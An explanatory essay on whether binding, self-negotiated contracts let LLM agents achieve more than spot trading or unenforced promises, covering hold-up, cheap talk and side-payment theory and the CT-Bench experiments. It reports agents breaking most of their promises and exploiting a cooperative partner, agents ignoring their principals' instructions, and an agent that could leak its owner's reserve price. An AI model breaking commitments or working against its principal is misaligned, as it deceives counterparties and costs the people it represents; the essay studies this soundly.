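# Do Self-Negotiated Contracts Help LLM Agents Cooperate Better Than Trading Does?

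## Trading, promises and contracts between AI agents

A self-negotiated contract between AI agents is an agreement whose terms the agents work out in conversation and a third party or computer program then enforces. Software already negotiates, buys and sells for people. When two such programs deal with each other, they can trade on the spot, make promises, or sign a binding contract. Economists have studied the choice between these arrangements for decades, but for people and firms. Experiments with AI agents are recent, and the main one tests whether a contract leaves the two sides better off in total than plain trading does.

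### Agents and their principals

A large language model (LLM) is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce text. An LLM agent uses such a model to choose actions. It reads a message or the state of a game, then sends an offer, makes a payment or moves a piece. The person or firm it acts for is called the principal. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, use "principal" for anyone who deploys an agent, so a shopper and a shop may each be a principal in the same sale.

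Products of this kind are already on the market. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) mentions Pine AI's service, which negotiates bills by phone, and Google's "Ask for Me", which calls small businesses to ask about prices. Those agents deal with humans, whereas Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) put agents on both sides. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, interviewed 69 employees about what they would sell and what they might buy. Claude agents then posted listings and bargained in the company's chat channels without human approval. In the market whose deals were carried out, the agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees met afterwards to exchange the goods, including a snowboard and a bag of ping-pong balls.

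An agent with this kind of authority should put its principal first. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026), which presents the bargaining game CT-Bench and the main experiment on contracts, gives the example of a person who shares banking credentials with an agent. That person would not want the agent to give the money to charity, however good the cause, or to accept a poor deal because the other side asked nicely. In Li and Shi's more detailed example, the owner of a used car asks $15,000, would accept $12,000, and tells the agent to keep the lower figure private. If the buyer asks what the owner would really take, an agent that simply helps whoever is talking to it will answer, which could cost the owner up to $3,000.

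An agent can be loyal to its principal and still treat the other party decently. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, asks Claude to be honest and considerate towards the other party in a negotiation without representing that party's interests. So when researchers call LLM agents "self-interested", they mean that the agents pursue their principals' interests.

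But this is an assumption that the software does not guarantee. Older negotiation programs contained an explicit utility function, a formula that scores every possible outcome. With an LLM agent, according to *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025), the nearest equivalent is often a line in the prompt, the model's written instructions, and the model may follow that line badly. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), on bargaining in supply chains, therefore judges agents by their principal's economic interest and sets aside whether they bargain like humans. An agent can fail by that standard in two ways. It can give value to the other side, which is bad for its principal but leaves the total unchanged, or it can destroy value by delaying or by accepting a deal that is worse than no deal.

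### Gains from trade

Suppose Ana has four apples, Ben has four oranges, and each has an agent. Ana values an apple at 1 point and an orange at 3. Ben values an apple at 3 points and an orange at 1. They could make several deals.

| Deal | Ana's points | Ben's points | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deal | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Four apples for four oranges | 12 | 12 | 24 |
| Four apples for two oranges | 6 | 14 | 20 |
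| Four apples for one orange | 3 | 15 | 18 |

The even swap adds no fruit. It triples the total from 8 to 24 only because each piece ends up with the person who values it more. Economists call this increase the gains from trade. The sum in the last column is joint welfare. CT-Bench uses the same measure under the name "joint reward".

The 4 points in the first row are each player's *outside option*, the score they can secure without a deal. A player will refuse any voluntary deal that gives them less. Four apples for one orange would leave Ana with 3 points, so she would refuse it, even though it would more than double joint welfare. Because joint welfare can rise while one player loses, economists also ask whether a change is a *Pareto improvement*, meaning that it makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. The second and third deals in the table are Pareto improvements on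 no deal, and the last is not. Adding up points also assumes that one of Ana's points is worth the same as one of Ben's, which is harmless in a game with a common score but much less so between real people. A Pareto comparison doesn't need that assumption.

Two parties can both gain from an agreement and still disagree over how to divide the gains. CORE Econ's textbook unit *1.6 People in conflict over possible benefits* gives the example of a polluting smelter and a worker who could leave town. Their payoffs can add up to 220 at most. The firm would get 60 elsewhere and the worker 50, which leaves 110 to divide. Both do better than they would by parting ways if each gets some of the 110, but a larger share for one means a smaller share for the other.

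That quarrel gives each side a reason to hide what it wants, which can leave both worse off. Wyse and colleagues imagine someone who likes apples enough to give ten oranges for one, but pretends to like them less in order to give only five. Ana is in the same position. She would break even if she gave three apples for one orange, and if Ben's agent finds this out, it can push her towards the third row of the table. Her agent therefore has a reason to seem indifferent to oranges. If Ben's agent does the same with apples, the two may trade too little or not at all.

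### Swaps, promises and contracts

The two sides can exchange the fruit all at once. Neither then owes the other anything, so neither can cheat later. In CT-Bench's version, called *regular trading*, players exchange the coloured chips they need to cross the board as soon as one accepts the other's offer.

A house that has not been built yet cannot be exchanged this way. Wyse and colleagues give the example of a person who pays a contractor for a house that will not be ready for over a year. To illustrate the problem with invented figures, suppose the house is worth $300,000 to the client and costs the builder $200,000 to build, and they agree on a price of $250,000, paid in advance. Each gains $50,000 if the builder does the work. But once paid, the builder can keep the full $250,000 by disappearing. A client who expects this will not pay, so the house is not built and the two lose a joint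 gain of $100,000.

This is the *hold-up problem*, a reluctance to bear a cost first because the other side may not deliver afterwards. If the client pays at the end instead, the risk moves to the builder, who spends $200,000 on a house on someone else's land. The client can then offer only $120,000, and the builder, who has already spent the money and has no other buyer, is better off accepting than getting nothing. Many economists use the term only for this second case, in which one party exploits an investment the other has made specifically for their relationship. Wyse and colleagues use it more broadly, for any deal in which one side bears a cost early and benefits later. Paying in stages helps because each side risks less at a time, but someone still has to go first at every stage.

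The builder can promise to finish, but in a one-off deal that no court will enforce, the promise is *cheap talk*, which *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) defines as "costless, nonbinding, nonverifiable messages" that may affect what the listener believes. According to the paper, such messages can still be useful. Two colleagues who want to have dinner together can settle on a restaurant just by talking, because an announcement like "I'm off to Eatery 2" passes two tests. The speaker wants the listener to believe it only if it is true, and once the listener believes it, the speaker has every reason to go there. The builder's promise fails both tests. A builder who plans to abandon the job wants the client to believe the promise just as much as an honest builder does, and the client's trust gives the builder no new reason to do the work.

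Farrell and Rabin show the same failure in a joint project. If Susan and Roberto both work hard, each gets 7. If both slack, each gets 6. If only one works hard, the slacker gets 8 and the worker gets 5. Susan may promise to work hard, but she earns one point more by slacking whatever Roberto does (8 instead of 7 if he works, 6 instead of 5 if he slacks). The same is true for him. Talking does not change these numbers, so two players who care only about their own payoffs end up with 6 each instead of 7.

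Farrell and Rabin remark that people seem to lie less than game theory suggests they should. LLMs learned from text that people wrote, but they may or may not have picked up the habit of keeping their word, so how often they keep a promise that nothing enforces has to be measured. CT-Bench tests this with its *Pay-for-Partner* rule, under which a player promises to pay for some of the partner's later moves but can break the promise when the time comes.

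Outside the laboratory, institutions usually give people a reason to keep their promises. Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, list repeated dealings, reputation and third-party enforcement as institutions that can do this. They note that without them, keeping an agreement may not be in either party's individual interest, even when both would be better off if both kept it. Wyse and colleagues doubt that reputation will do much to make AI agents keep agreements, because anyone can start an agent and shut it down at will, and an agent that may soon be gone has little reputation to lose. This seems right for anonymous agents but is less convincing for a well-known retailer's purchasing agent, since the retailer will remain after the agent is shut down. Agreements in Project Deal had plenty of institutional support, because the traders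 were colleagues and Anthropic settled the payments by adjusting the gift card that each participant received at the end.

A contract deliberately gives a promise the support it needs. Suppose the client and the builder sign one, and a court will order a builder who disappears to return the $250,000 and pay $20,000 in damages. Disappearing now costs the builder $20,000, while building still earns $50,000, so the client can now believe the same promise. The court has to know what the two agreed, which is why Wyse and colleagues describe a contract as an external record that all parties can inspect and sign. The record may be a note on a napkin, pages of legal prose, or code that carries out the terms when it runs. A contract may cover goods or work, or it may transfer part of one player's reward to the other depending on what they do, which is called a side payment.

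A written agreement is still a promise if no court or program enforces it, however detailed its terms. Usage of the word "contract" varies, though. Sajja and colleagues, for example, study "contracts" that their agents are free to break.

Enforceable contracts have always been expensive relative to small deals. Shahidi and colleagues count negotiating terms, writing contracts and monitoring compliance among the costs of using a market, and they think AI agents could do these tasks very cheaply. If they are right, contracts could spread to many dealings that now rest on trust or never happen, and whether agents write good contracts would matter in practice.

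### Three comparisons

"Self-negotiated" means that the agents choose the terms. According to Wyse and colleagues, researchers in much of the earlier work on contracts between learning programs fixed the form of the contract and let the agents bargain only over a number within it. In CT-Bench, the agents decide through conversation who owes what to whom, though the designers still determine what a contract can cover and how it is enforced. Because the agents are free to agree to bad terms, which a program will enforce as strictly as good ones, the experiment also tests their skill at choosing terms.

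The question is whether agents that can make such a contract reach a higher joint welfare than the same agents reach by immediate trading. This is easy to confuse with comparing the contract to no dealings at all, or to promises that nobody enforces. The fruit and house examples show how much the answers to these comparisons can differ if everyone involved is selfish, foresees what the others will do and bargains well.

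| Joint welfare with | Fruit (points) | House (gain in dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| No dealings | 8 | 0 |
| Unenforced promises | 8 | 0 |
| Immediate trading | 24 | 0 |
| An enforced contract | 24 | 100,000 |

For Ana and Ben, a contract is worth 16 points more than no dealings, and also 16 more than promises, because with promises whoever hands over fruit first gets nothing back. It gains them nothing over immediate trading, since the swap already achieves everything possible. For the client and the builder, a contract is worth $100,000 more than no dealings, promises or immediate trading, as there is no house to swap. If Ana's agent bargains badly and agrees to give four apples for two oranges, the contract yields 20 points, which is 12 more than no dealings but 4 fewer than the trade the two could have made without it.

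The same care applies to CT-Bench, where a contract is always added to the ordinary rules of the game. Under regular trading, the experiment compares trading plus a contract with trading alone, which is the comparison needed to answer the question. Under Pay-for-Partner, players without a contract have only breakable promises, so any gain from a contract is measured against promises.

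## When theory says a contract should beat trading

Under ideal conditions, plain trading leaves a contract little to improve. *Negotiating Socially Optimal Allocations of Resources* (Endriss, Maudet and colleagues, 2006) builds on Tuomas Sandholm's earlier work on programs that share out tasks. In its model, each agent owns some indivisible items and assigns a value to every bundle it might own. Agents can exchange any number of items and pay each other, and each agent accepts a deal only if the deal leaves it better off. Endriss and colleagues prove that such agents always reach the division of items with the highest total value, whichever deals they make along the way.

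Payments between agents cancel out, so a deal that makes everyone involved better off must raise the total value of what they own. Conversely, if a deal would raise the total, the agents can set payments so that everyone involved gains. For example, if a deal between three agents would raise the total by 6 points, each can come out 2 points ahead. So as long as the total is below its maximum, there is a deal that everyone involved would accept. Since every deal raises the total and there are a finite number of ways to divide the items, trading must eventually stop, and it can stop only at the maximum.

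Much of a contract's theoretical advantage over trading comes from payments. Suppose Ana's agent has bargained badly and given Ben all four apples for two oranges, so that joint welfare is 20 instead of 24. Ana values Ben's two remaining oranges at 3 points each and he values them at 1, but she has nothing left that he wants more than she does. If they can only barter, they are stuck at 20. With money, she can pay him the equivalent of 2 points for each orange. Both gain, and the total reaches 24. Endriss and colleagues prove that agents without money still reach a Pareto optimal division, one in which nobody can gain unless somebody else loses, but its total may fall short of the maximum. CT-Bench's regular trading is barter in chips, so a contract that moves points between the players could help even where every swap is immediate.

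The agents must also be free to propose deals involving any number of items and agents. In one of the paper's examples, a seller values a pair of items at 7 and a buyer values the pair at 8. The buyer can pay 7.5 for both, but no sale of a single item works, because the seller would lose 4 or 5 in value and the buyer would gain only 3. Endriss and colleagues show that almost any deal can be necessary to reach the best allocation under some set of values. The exceptions are deals that can be split into separate deals between separate groups of agents. When a bundle is worth the sum of its items' values, as with the fruit, and money is available, selling one item at a time is enough.

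Endriss and colleagues' model assumes that a deal is complete as soon as the agents agree on it, and that each agent cares only about the items it owns. A contract can help when either assumption fails. Real agents can also miss good trades because they never think of the right package, or because each hides how much it wants something, though Endriss and colleagues assume agents don't hide this. A contract doesn't obviously solve either problem, since the agents have to find its terms and bargain over them too.

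### What a side payment changes

The house fails the first assumption because the builder delivers a year later. Susan and Roberto's joint project fails both, because neither can hand over a year's work on the spot and each one's work benefits the other. Subtracting 5 from all their payoffs gives the version of the *prisoner's dilemma* that *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses to test LLM agents. If both work, each gets 2, and if both slack, each gets 1. If only one works, the slacker gets 3 and the worker 0. Working lowers the worker's own payoff by 1 point and raises the other person's by 2. Joint welfare is therefore highest when both work, but both slacking is the game's only *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own.

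Now suppose they sign a contract under which whoever slacks while the other works gives the other *t* points. The table lists Susan's payoff first.

| | Roberto works | Roberto slacks |
|---|---|---|
| Susan works | 2, 2 | *t*, 3 − *t* |
| Susan slacks | 3 − *t*, *t* | 1, 1 |

If Roberto works, Susan gets 2 by working and 3 − *t* by slacking. If he slacks, she gets *t* by working and 1 by slacking. In both cases, working is better for her when *t* is more than 1, and the same holds for him. With a payment of 1.5, for instance, both will work whatever they expect of each other, so neither has to pay and joint welfare rises from 2 to 4.

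The payment works only because it depends on what Roberto and Susan do. If Roberto gave Susan 1.5 points at the start, she would keep them and still gain a point by slacking. *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* (2022) makes this point about "gifting", which leaves the Nash equilibria unchanged because agents can give each other reward but cannot bind themselves to do so.

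Economists trace the idea that people can bargain their way out of such problems to Ronald Coase's 1960 work. The resulting Coase theorem assumes perfect property rights, perfectly enforceable contracts, no transaction costs, preferences that everyone knows, and rational parties (Bar-Gill and Engel, 2016, *Bargaining in the Absence of Property Rights*). Software may come close to perfect enforcement and zero transaction costs. Whether LLM agents bargain rationally is an open question, and an agent that protects its principal will often hide the principal's preferences.

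### A contract for any game

The same approach works in far more complicated games. Haupt, Christoffersen and colleagues (2024) study *Markov games* in *Formal contracts mitigate social dilemmas in multi-agent reinforcement learning*. In these games, several agents act step by step, and each collects rewards as their actions change the situation. Before play begins, one agent proposes a contract that sets how much reward will pass between the agents, depending on the situation and their actions. The contract binds them only if everyone accepts it. Otherwise they play the original game.

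Haupt and colleagues prove that every *subgame-perfect equilibrium* of the game with contracts produces the highest possible total reward. In such an equilibrium, no agent can gain by changing its own plan at any point in the game, including points that play never reaches. This rules out threats that an agent would not want to carry out when the time came.

The theorem holds because the proposer can write a contract that keeps every agent to the course of play with the highest total. The contract sets a fine for departing from that course, larger than anything an agent could gain by departing, like the refund and damages in the house example. It also includes a transfer at signing that leaves each of the other agents as well off as if it had refused, so they accept. The proposer keeps everything left over and therefore wants the total to be as large as possible. A lower total cannot be an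 equilibrium, because the proposer could switch to this contract, offer the others slightly more than they were getting, and still gain.

The theorem concerns the total points, not how fairly they are divided. If Susan proposes the contract, she can demand 1 point from Roberto at signing. Both then work, and she ends up with 3 points and he with 1, the same as he would have had without a contract.

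The guarantee of maximum welfare also needs strong assumptions, including that the agents observe everything that matters. Suppose the enforcer can see that exactly one of the two slacked, but not which one. The contract then has to name the payer in advance. If it names Susan, Roberto gains by slacking, since he gets both the usual extra point and her payment. If it names Roberto, Susan has the same incentive. Haupt and colleagues show that a richer choice of contracts leads to higher welfare even when agents see only part of the situation, but their guarantee of the maximum requires full observation.

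The available contracts must also include the fines and transfers that the proof uses, and every agent must consent. According to *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL*, an earlier version of the work, the result can fail if more than one agent can propose contracts. In CT-Bench, the two players negotiate the terms in conversation, and either can propose them. The theorem is therefore a reason to expect gains there, but it does not strictly apply.

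### Promises made without consent

Side payments can do harm when a player can commit to them without anyone else's agreement. *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) shows this with a version of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other. If Driver 1 swerves and Driver 2 goes straight, they get 1 and 2, for the highest total of 3. If Driver 1 goes straight and Driver 2 swerves, they get 2 and 0. If both swerve, they get nothing, and if both go straight, they crash and each loses 10.

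Driver 1 now makes a binding promise to pay 20 points to Driver 2 if Driver 1 swerves and Driver 2 goes straight. Swerving could then leave Driver 1 with −19, which is worse than a crash. Driver 1 will therefore go straight whatever Driver 2 does, and Driver 2 has to swerve. Driver 1 never pays the 20 points and gains a point, but the total falls from 3 to 2.

Jackson and Wilkie (2005), in *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms*, analyzed in general what happens when players announce such promises simultaneously and then play. In their main example, two people can each contribute to something both will use. Each gets 2 points if both contribute and 0 if neither does. If only one contributes, the contributor gets −1 and the other gets 4. If each promises the other 2 points for contributing, both contributing becomes an equilibrium.

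But Kim can do better by instead promising Lee 1.1 points for every contribution that either of them makes. Contributing is then no longer worthwhile for Kim, while Lee still gains slightly by contributing. Kim ends up with 2.9 points and Lee with 0.1, a total of 3 instead of 4. Lee has the same incentive to switch promises, so the efficient pair of promises is unstable.

Jackson and Wilkie test such cases using the *solo payoff*, the most a player could secure if nobody else could promise anything. Kim's is 3, or slightly less, because Kim can pay Lee just over 1 point to contribute alone. Lee's is the same. An outcome can last only if it gives each player at least their solo payoff, and no outcome in this game gives both of them 3.

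Susan and Roberto's game passes the test. Susan could pay Roberto just over 1 point to work while she slacked, but that would leave her with almost 2, and she already gets 2 when both work. Roberto has no reason to make such an offer either. The game also passes Jackson and Wilkie's stricter test, which accounts for the promises that sustain cooperation. Unilateral side payments can therefore achieve cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma with CoopEval's payoffs, though not with all payoffs. Tewolde and colleagues are too sweeping when they cite this work for the claim that such payments "will not achieve cooperation" in the prisoner's dilemma.

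To limit the damage, Jackson and Wilkie suggest a clause that forbids the parties to make further contracts, or a neutral third party who holds deposits. The third party makes a promise harder to cancel. Suppose Kim promises to pay Lee a large sum if Kim doesn't contribute. Lee can cancel that promise by offering to pay the same sum back. But if Kim must also pay an outsider, Lee would have to refund both payments after receiving only one.

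Geffner and colleagues keep the unilateral promises but make them small. Players commit to payments in rounds, with a cap on how much each can add per round, and a new round begins only if everyone agrees. In one of their games, two players get nothing if both choose A, and each loses 2 if they choose differently. If both choose B, one gets 10 and the other loses 3. This outcome has the highest total, but the player who would lose 3 will not choose B. So in each of six rounds, the other player promises to pay 1 more point if both choose B, which changes the payoffs to 4 and 3. If either player departs from this schedule, the rounds end and both choose A. The threat remains believable because a single capped promise is too small to make either player abandon A while the other sticks to it.

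They prove that this works very widely. If the players start from a Nash equilibrium that survives small changes in the payoffs, as the vast majority do, a suitable cap lets them reach any division of the maximum total that leaves each of them better off than before. Jackson and Wilkie's result is therefore an argument about how agents should be able to commit, not a reason to expect side payments to fail in general. CT-Bench avoids the problem more simply if both players have to agree to a contract before it binds them, since Driver 2 would never sign Driver 1's promise.

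Voluntary contracts can work less well in larger groups. In *Confining the Coase Theorem*, Ellingsen and Paltseva (2016) find that two players in their model negotiate efficient outcomes even if either may stay away. With three or more, a player can gain by staying out and benefiting from what the others agree. Two-player experiments may therefore overstate how well contracts would work in markets with many agents.

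### A good outcome that agents can miss

Theorem 1 in CoopEval applies to any one-shot game with a Nash equilibrium and another outcome that every player prefers. If the players can make contracts, there is a subgame-perfect equilibrium that gives them the payoffs of the better outcome, which for Susan and Roberto means 2 points each. In the proof, the players agree on a contract that supports the better outcome and fall back on the original equilibrium if anyone departs from the plan. The theorem does not guarantee that agents will find this better equilibrium.

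But as Tewolde and colleagues note, rejecting the contract and defecting remains an equilibrium too. If Susan is sure that Roberto will not sign, her signature changes nothing, so she loses nothing by refusing. He can reason the same way, and they end up with 1 point each although the contract would have given them 2 each. Haupt and colleagues' theorem rules out such outcomes, but it assumes a stricter procedure in which a single agent makes the offer. Under looser rules, agents have to expect cooperation from each other before a contract can help them, and only experiments can show whether LLM agents do.

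### Where to expect a gain over trading

A contract can add the most to immediate trading when one side must deliver later, as the builder does, or when one player's actions affect the other in a way that no swap accounts for, as Susan's work does. A contract can also improve somewhat on barter by transferring points, which can make a deal possible when one side has no goods that the other wants.

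In each case, someone must enforce the terms, and the terms must be able to describe the good outcome. A contract that capped the penalty for slacking at half a point would not change how Susan and Roberto behave, even if a program enforced it reliably. Neither would a contract that could set only a fixed payment between them. Terms that cannot distinguish between circumstances cause a similar problem.

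For CT-Bench, the theory suggests that contracts should bring a large gain under Pay-for-Partner, since selfish players would otherwise break their promises. Under regular trading, contracts should add little if the players are ideal bargainers who can swap all the chips they need at once. In both cases, a player who foresees the consequences signs only if signing is at least as good as refusing, so the two players' total cannot fall below what they would have reached after a refusal. If LLM agents do worse with a contract than without one, they have probably misjudged its terms or what they could have gained by trading.

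## What agents achieve by trading alone

When Wyse and colleagues ran CT-Bench without contracts, language models traded worse than ideal bargainers would, but they gained much more from promises than selfish players would be expected to.

### From Colored Trails to CT-Bench

CT-Bench adapts the game Colored Trails. Grosz, Kraus and colleagues introduced the game in *The Influence of Social Dependencies on Decision-Making* (2004) to compare how people and programs make decisions in groups. Players cross a board of coloured squares and hand in a chip of the matching colour for each square they enter. A player who lacks a colour has to get it from another player.

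In the 2004 experiments, four players exchanged messages and then sent each other chips simultaneously. They did not have to send what they had promised. If players care only about their own scores, theory predicts that nobody will send a chip. Players gain nothing by sending chips at the last opportunity, so everyone keeps them. That leaves no reason to send any at the previous opportunity, and so on back to the start.

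People didn't play as the theory predicts. In groups of four students at Bar-Ilan University, about 2.5 players reached the goal on average. Grosz and colleagues also asked other students to program agents for the game. The programs played closer to the theory and scored lower, with only 1.1 or 1.2 players per group reaching the goal on average. The difference was especially large for players who could finish without help. In that position, 81% of the programs neither sent nor received a chip, compared with 11% of the people.

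Researchers have since used the game in many forms. *Human-Agent Decision-making* (2016) lists one with two players, full information and agreements that nobody enforces. CT-Bench's promise rule puts its agents in a setting close to this one.

### The rules and the boards

In CT-Bench, two players, Red and Blue, start in the top left corner of a 4-by-4 board and try to reach the bottom right. Those two corners are green, and seven of the other squares are red and seven are blue. Red starts with 14 red chips and 2 green ones, and Blue starts with 14 blue chips and 2 green ones. On each turn, a player may propose a trade, which the other accepts or rejects, and may then use up a chip to move one square. The game ends when both players have reached the bottom right corner, when neither can move, or after three turns in a row without a move or a trade.

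A player who reaches the goal gets 20 points plus 5 for every chip left over, while one who doesn't gets 0 regardless of chips. The shortest route takes six moves, which leaves 10 of the 16 chips and earns 70 points, so the highest possible joint reward is 140. Normalized joint reward is the sum of the two players' points divided by 140.

A leftover chip is worth the same 5 points to either player who finishes, unlike Ana and Ben's fruit, so swapping chips creates value mainly by helping a stuck player reach the goal. How often a swap can do this depends on the board's layout. Wyse and colleagues generated all 3,432 possible boards, sorted them by which players can finish alone, and drew 80 for the experiment.

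| Board type | Number of boards | Who can finish alone | Joint reward without any dealings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 20 | Both | 140 |
| Mutually Dependent | 20 | Neither | 0 |
| Asymmetric | 40 | Only Red | 70 |

On the Mutually Dependent boards, each player needs exactly two chips from the other. On the Asymmetric boards, Blue needs at least one. The last column assumes that players who can finish alone take a shortest route. Across all 80 boards, it averages 70 points, or a normalized joint reward of 0.5, and both players finish on only a quarter of the boards. Useful trading has to improve on those two figures.

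The prompt begins, "You are a selfish agent who only cares about your own score." It tells the model to cooperate only if doing so strictly benefits it. Wyse and colleagues wanted to test bargaining rather than path-finding, so the prompt also lists each player's best route, the one for which that player is missing the fewest chips. Each agent can see the board and the other's chips, so the agents have little private information.

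The six models were OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Anthropic's Haiku 4.5, Meta's Llama Maverick and Llama Scout, and Alibaba's Qwen-3-235B and Qwen-3-30B. All date from 2025 and are well behind the best models of late 2026. In the main experiment, each model played against a copy of itself, usually once per board. GPT-4.1 played the promise version five times per board, and its joint reward varied more than twice as much between boards as between repeats of the same board. One game per board is therefore enough to estimate averages, though not to draw conclusions about any one board.

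### A board on which only Blue needs help

The following board is invented but follows the rules. Letters mark the rows and numbers the columns.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Start | Red | Red | Red |
| B | Red | Blue | Blue | Red |
| C | Blue | Blue | Blue | Red |
| D | Red | Blue | Blue | Goal |

Red can take a shortest route, along the top and down the right-hand side, without needing a blue chip, so Red's outside option is 70. Blue is stuck because both squares next to the start are red. With one red chip, Blue could step down to B1 and reach the goal over four blue squares. Under regular trading, the two can agree on any of these trades for that chip.

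| Price of one red chip | Red's score | Blue's score | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deal | 70 | 0 | 70 |
| One blue chip | 70 | 70 | 140 |
| Two blue chips | 75 | 65 | 140 |
| Ten blue chips | 115 | 25 | 140 |

Every deal doubles the players' combined score, and the terms only determine how they divide it. Red gains nothing from an even swap, though it looks the fairest, because Red gives up one chip worth 5 points and receives another worth 5. An agent that cooperates only when it strictly benefits therefore refuses. Blue can solve this by offering a second blue chip. Blue then gives up 5 more points but still ends up 65 points better off than with no deal.

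### The same board with promises

Under Pay-for-Partner, the players can only promise to pay for each other's moves, so a promise from Blue helps Red only if Red steps on blue squares. Red's obvious route has none. In regular trading, by contrast, a player who makes a good deal keeps the extra chips and continues on its planned route.

To profit, Red must find another route, such as A2, A3, B3, C3 and C4, which is just as short and crosses two blue squares that Blue can pay for. If Red pays for one of Blue's moves in return, the scores are again 75 and 65. The prompt does not show Red this option, since the route it lists for Red needs no blue chips.

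Even if Red finds the route, someone has to pay first.

| What happens | Red's score | Blue's score | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep their promises | 75 | 65 | 140 |
| Red pays first, then Blue refuses | 65 | 75 | 140 |
| Blue pays first, then Red refuses | 80 | 0 | 80 |

Once Red has paid for the step to B1, Blue needs nothing more and gains 10 points by breaking its promise. Red then has to finish its route over red squares at its own expense and ends up 5 points below its outside option. If Red foresees this, it won't pay. Blue could offer to pay first, since its chips are worthless if it never arrives, but a selfish Red would take the two free moves and leave Blue at the start. This is a small-scale version of the hold-up problem in the house example.

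The two betrayals affect joint reward very differently. When Blue breaks its promise, 10 points move from Red to Blue and the joint reward stays at 140. When Red breaks its promise, the joint reward falls by 60, because Blue never arrives. A high rate of broken promises therefore doesn't always mean a low joint reward, and agents that never break a promise can still do badly if they make too few.

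### Results without contracts

Wyse and colleagues also recorded how often both players finished, how often both beat their outside options, and the share of promised payments that players failed to make. This share, which they call the defection rate, includes cases where the player had run out of the right chips.

| Model | Normalized joint reward, trading | Normalized joint reward, promises | Both finish, trading | Both finish, promises | Defection rate |
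|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 54% | 43% | 23% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 0.76 | 0.91 | 53% | 82% | 1% |
| Llama Maverick | 0.91 | 0.97 | 84% | 95% | 13% |
| Llama Scout | 0.86 | 0.84 | 78% | 71% | 53% |
| Qwen-3-235B | 0.84 | 0.66 | 70% | 44% | 39% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 0.74 | 0.52 | 51% | 26% | 94% |
| All models | 0.81 | 0.77 | 65% | 60% | 32% |

Inequality was the same under both rules, with an average Gini coefficient of 0.18. In this game, the coefficient runs from 0 when scores are equal to 0.5 when one player gets everything.

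With regular trading, the agents did much better than the 0.5 they could have reached without making deals, but they missed more than a third of the possible improvement. Little of that loss came from the Mutually Dependent boards, where normalized joint reward averaged 0.93. If the agents lost nothing on the Independent boards, the Asymmetric boards must have averaged about 0.66, so Blue would have reached the goal on only about a third of them. Both players beat their outside options on 20% of the Asymmetric boards, although an uneven swap like the one above would usually have made that possible.

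An agent that trades when both players need to, and otherwise doesn't help Blue, would score 0.75, and both players would finish on half the boards. GPT-4.1 and Haiku 4.5 came very close to these results. They resemble the student-built programs of 2004, most of which did nothing when they could finish alone. The prompt may have contributed to this behavior. If it had told the agents to help when they would lose nothing by it, Red could have accepted even swaps, and a contract would have had less room to improve on regular trading.

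The Llama models reached higher joint rewards partly because they didn't follow the prompt. Wyse and colleagues count a trade as "bad" if a player who doesn't need to trade gains nothing from it, and both Llama models made far more of these trades than the others. The even swap on the board above counts as bad for Red, though it doubles joint reward. Llama Maverick has the highest joint reward in the table, but a principal who wanted a selfish agent would have reason to be dissatisfied with it.

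This matters even more for the promise results. The agents averaged 0.77 with promises that nobody enforces, only slightly less than with trading, although selfish players should achieve almost nothing that way. The two players never both beat their outside options on an Asymmetric board. But when Llama Maverick played, both players reached the goal on 95% of all boards, so Blue must have reached it on at least 90% of the Asymmetric ones. The same calculation gives a minimum of nearly two-thirds for Haiku 4.5. In all those Asymmetric games, Red helped Blue reach the goal and got no more than it could have got alone.

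So the joint reward from promises was high largely because some agents were more generous than their instructions allowed. Oddly, Haiku 4.5 was much more helpful with promises than with trades. One possible reason is that an agent making a promise doesn't have to give up a chip immediately, as it does in a trade. Haiku 4.5 almost always kept the promises it made.

Qwen-3-30B, at the other extreme, broke 94% of its promises. Its results of 0.52 and 26% are almost exactly what two players would achieve if they never dealt with each other, so the theory's pessimistic prediction was about right for this model.

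### When a promise-keeper meets a promise-breaker

A model that plays against a copy of itself has a partner as reliable as it is. Wyse and colleagues therefore also paired GPT-4.1 with two other models on the Mutually Dependent boards, where each player needs the other.

When GPT-4.1 traded with Haiku 4.5, it kept about three-quarters of its promises, while Haiku 4.5 kept all 81 of its own. Haiku 4.5's reliability helped the pair reach a combined average of 130 points or more, close to the maximum, but it also left Haiku 4.5 with 7 to 9 fewer points than GPT-4.1.

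A strong model can't make promises work on its own if its partner ignores them. Paired with GPT-4.1, Qwen-3-30B kept only 6 of its 133 promises across both move orders. When Qwen-3-30B moved first, it used GPT-4.1's resources for its moves, reached the goal and then stopped cooperating. It scored 51.5 on average, and GPT-4.1 scored 3.2. When GPT-4.1 moved first, Qwen-3-30B rejected its offers, and GPT-4.1 scored 0 while Qwen-3-30B scored 8.

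Agents broke promises about as often when they had the strongest reason to as they did overall. On some boards, both squares next to the goal have the same colour, so one player controls the other's last step before the goal. Once the controlling player's own route is secure, it gains nothing by keeping its promise. Players in this position defected about 30% of the time, roughly the average rate for all promises. Purely selfish players would have defected much more often.

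### Trading when values are private

CT-Bench's agents know almost everything that matters for a deal. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studies the harder case in which each player's values are private. Three players start with ten chips of each colour. Everyone values a green chip at $0.50, but each player has a secret value between $0.10 and $1.00 for every other colour. The players take turns making offers, nine in total, and a trade takes effect as soon as someone accepts.

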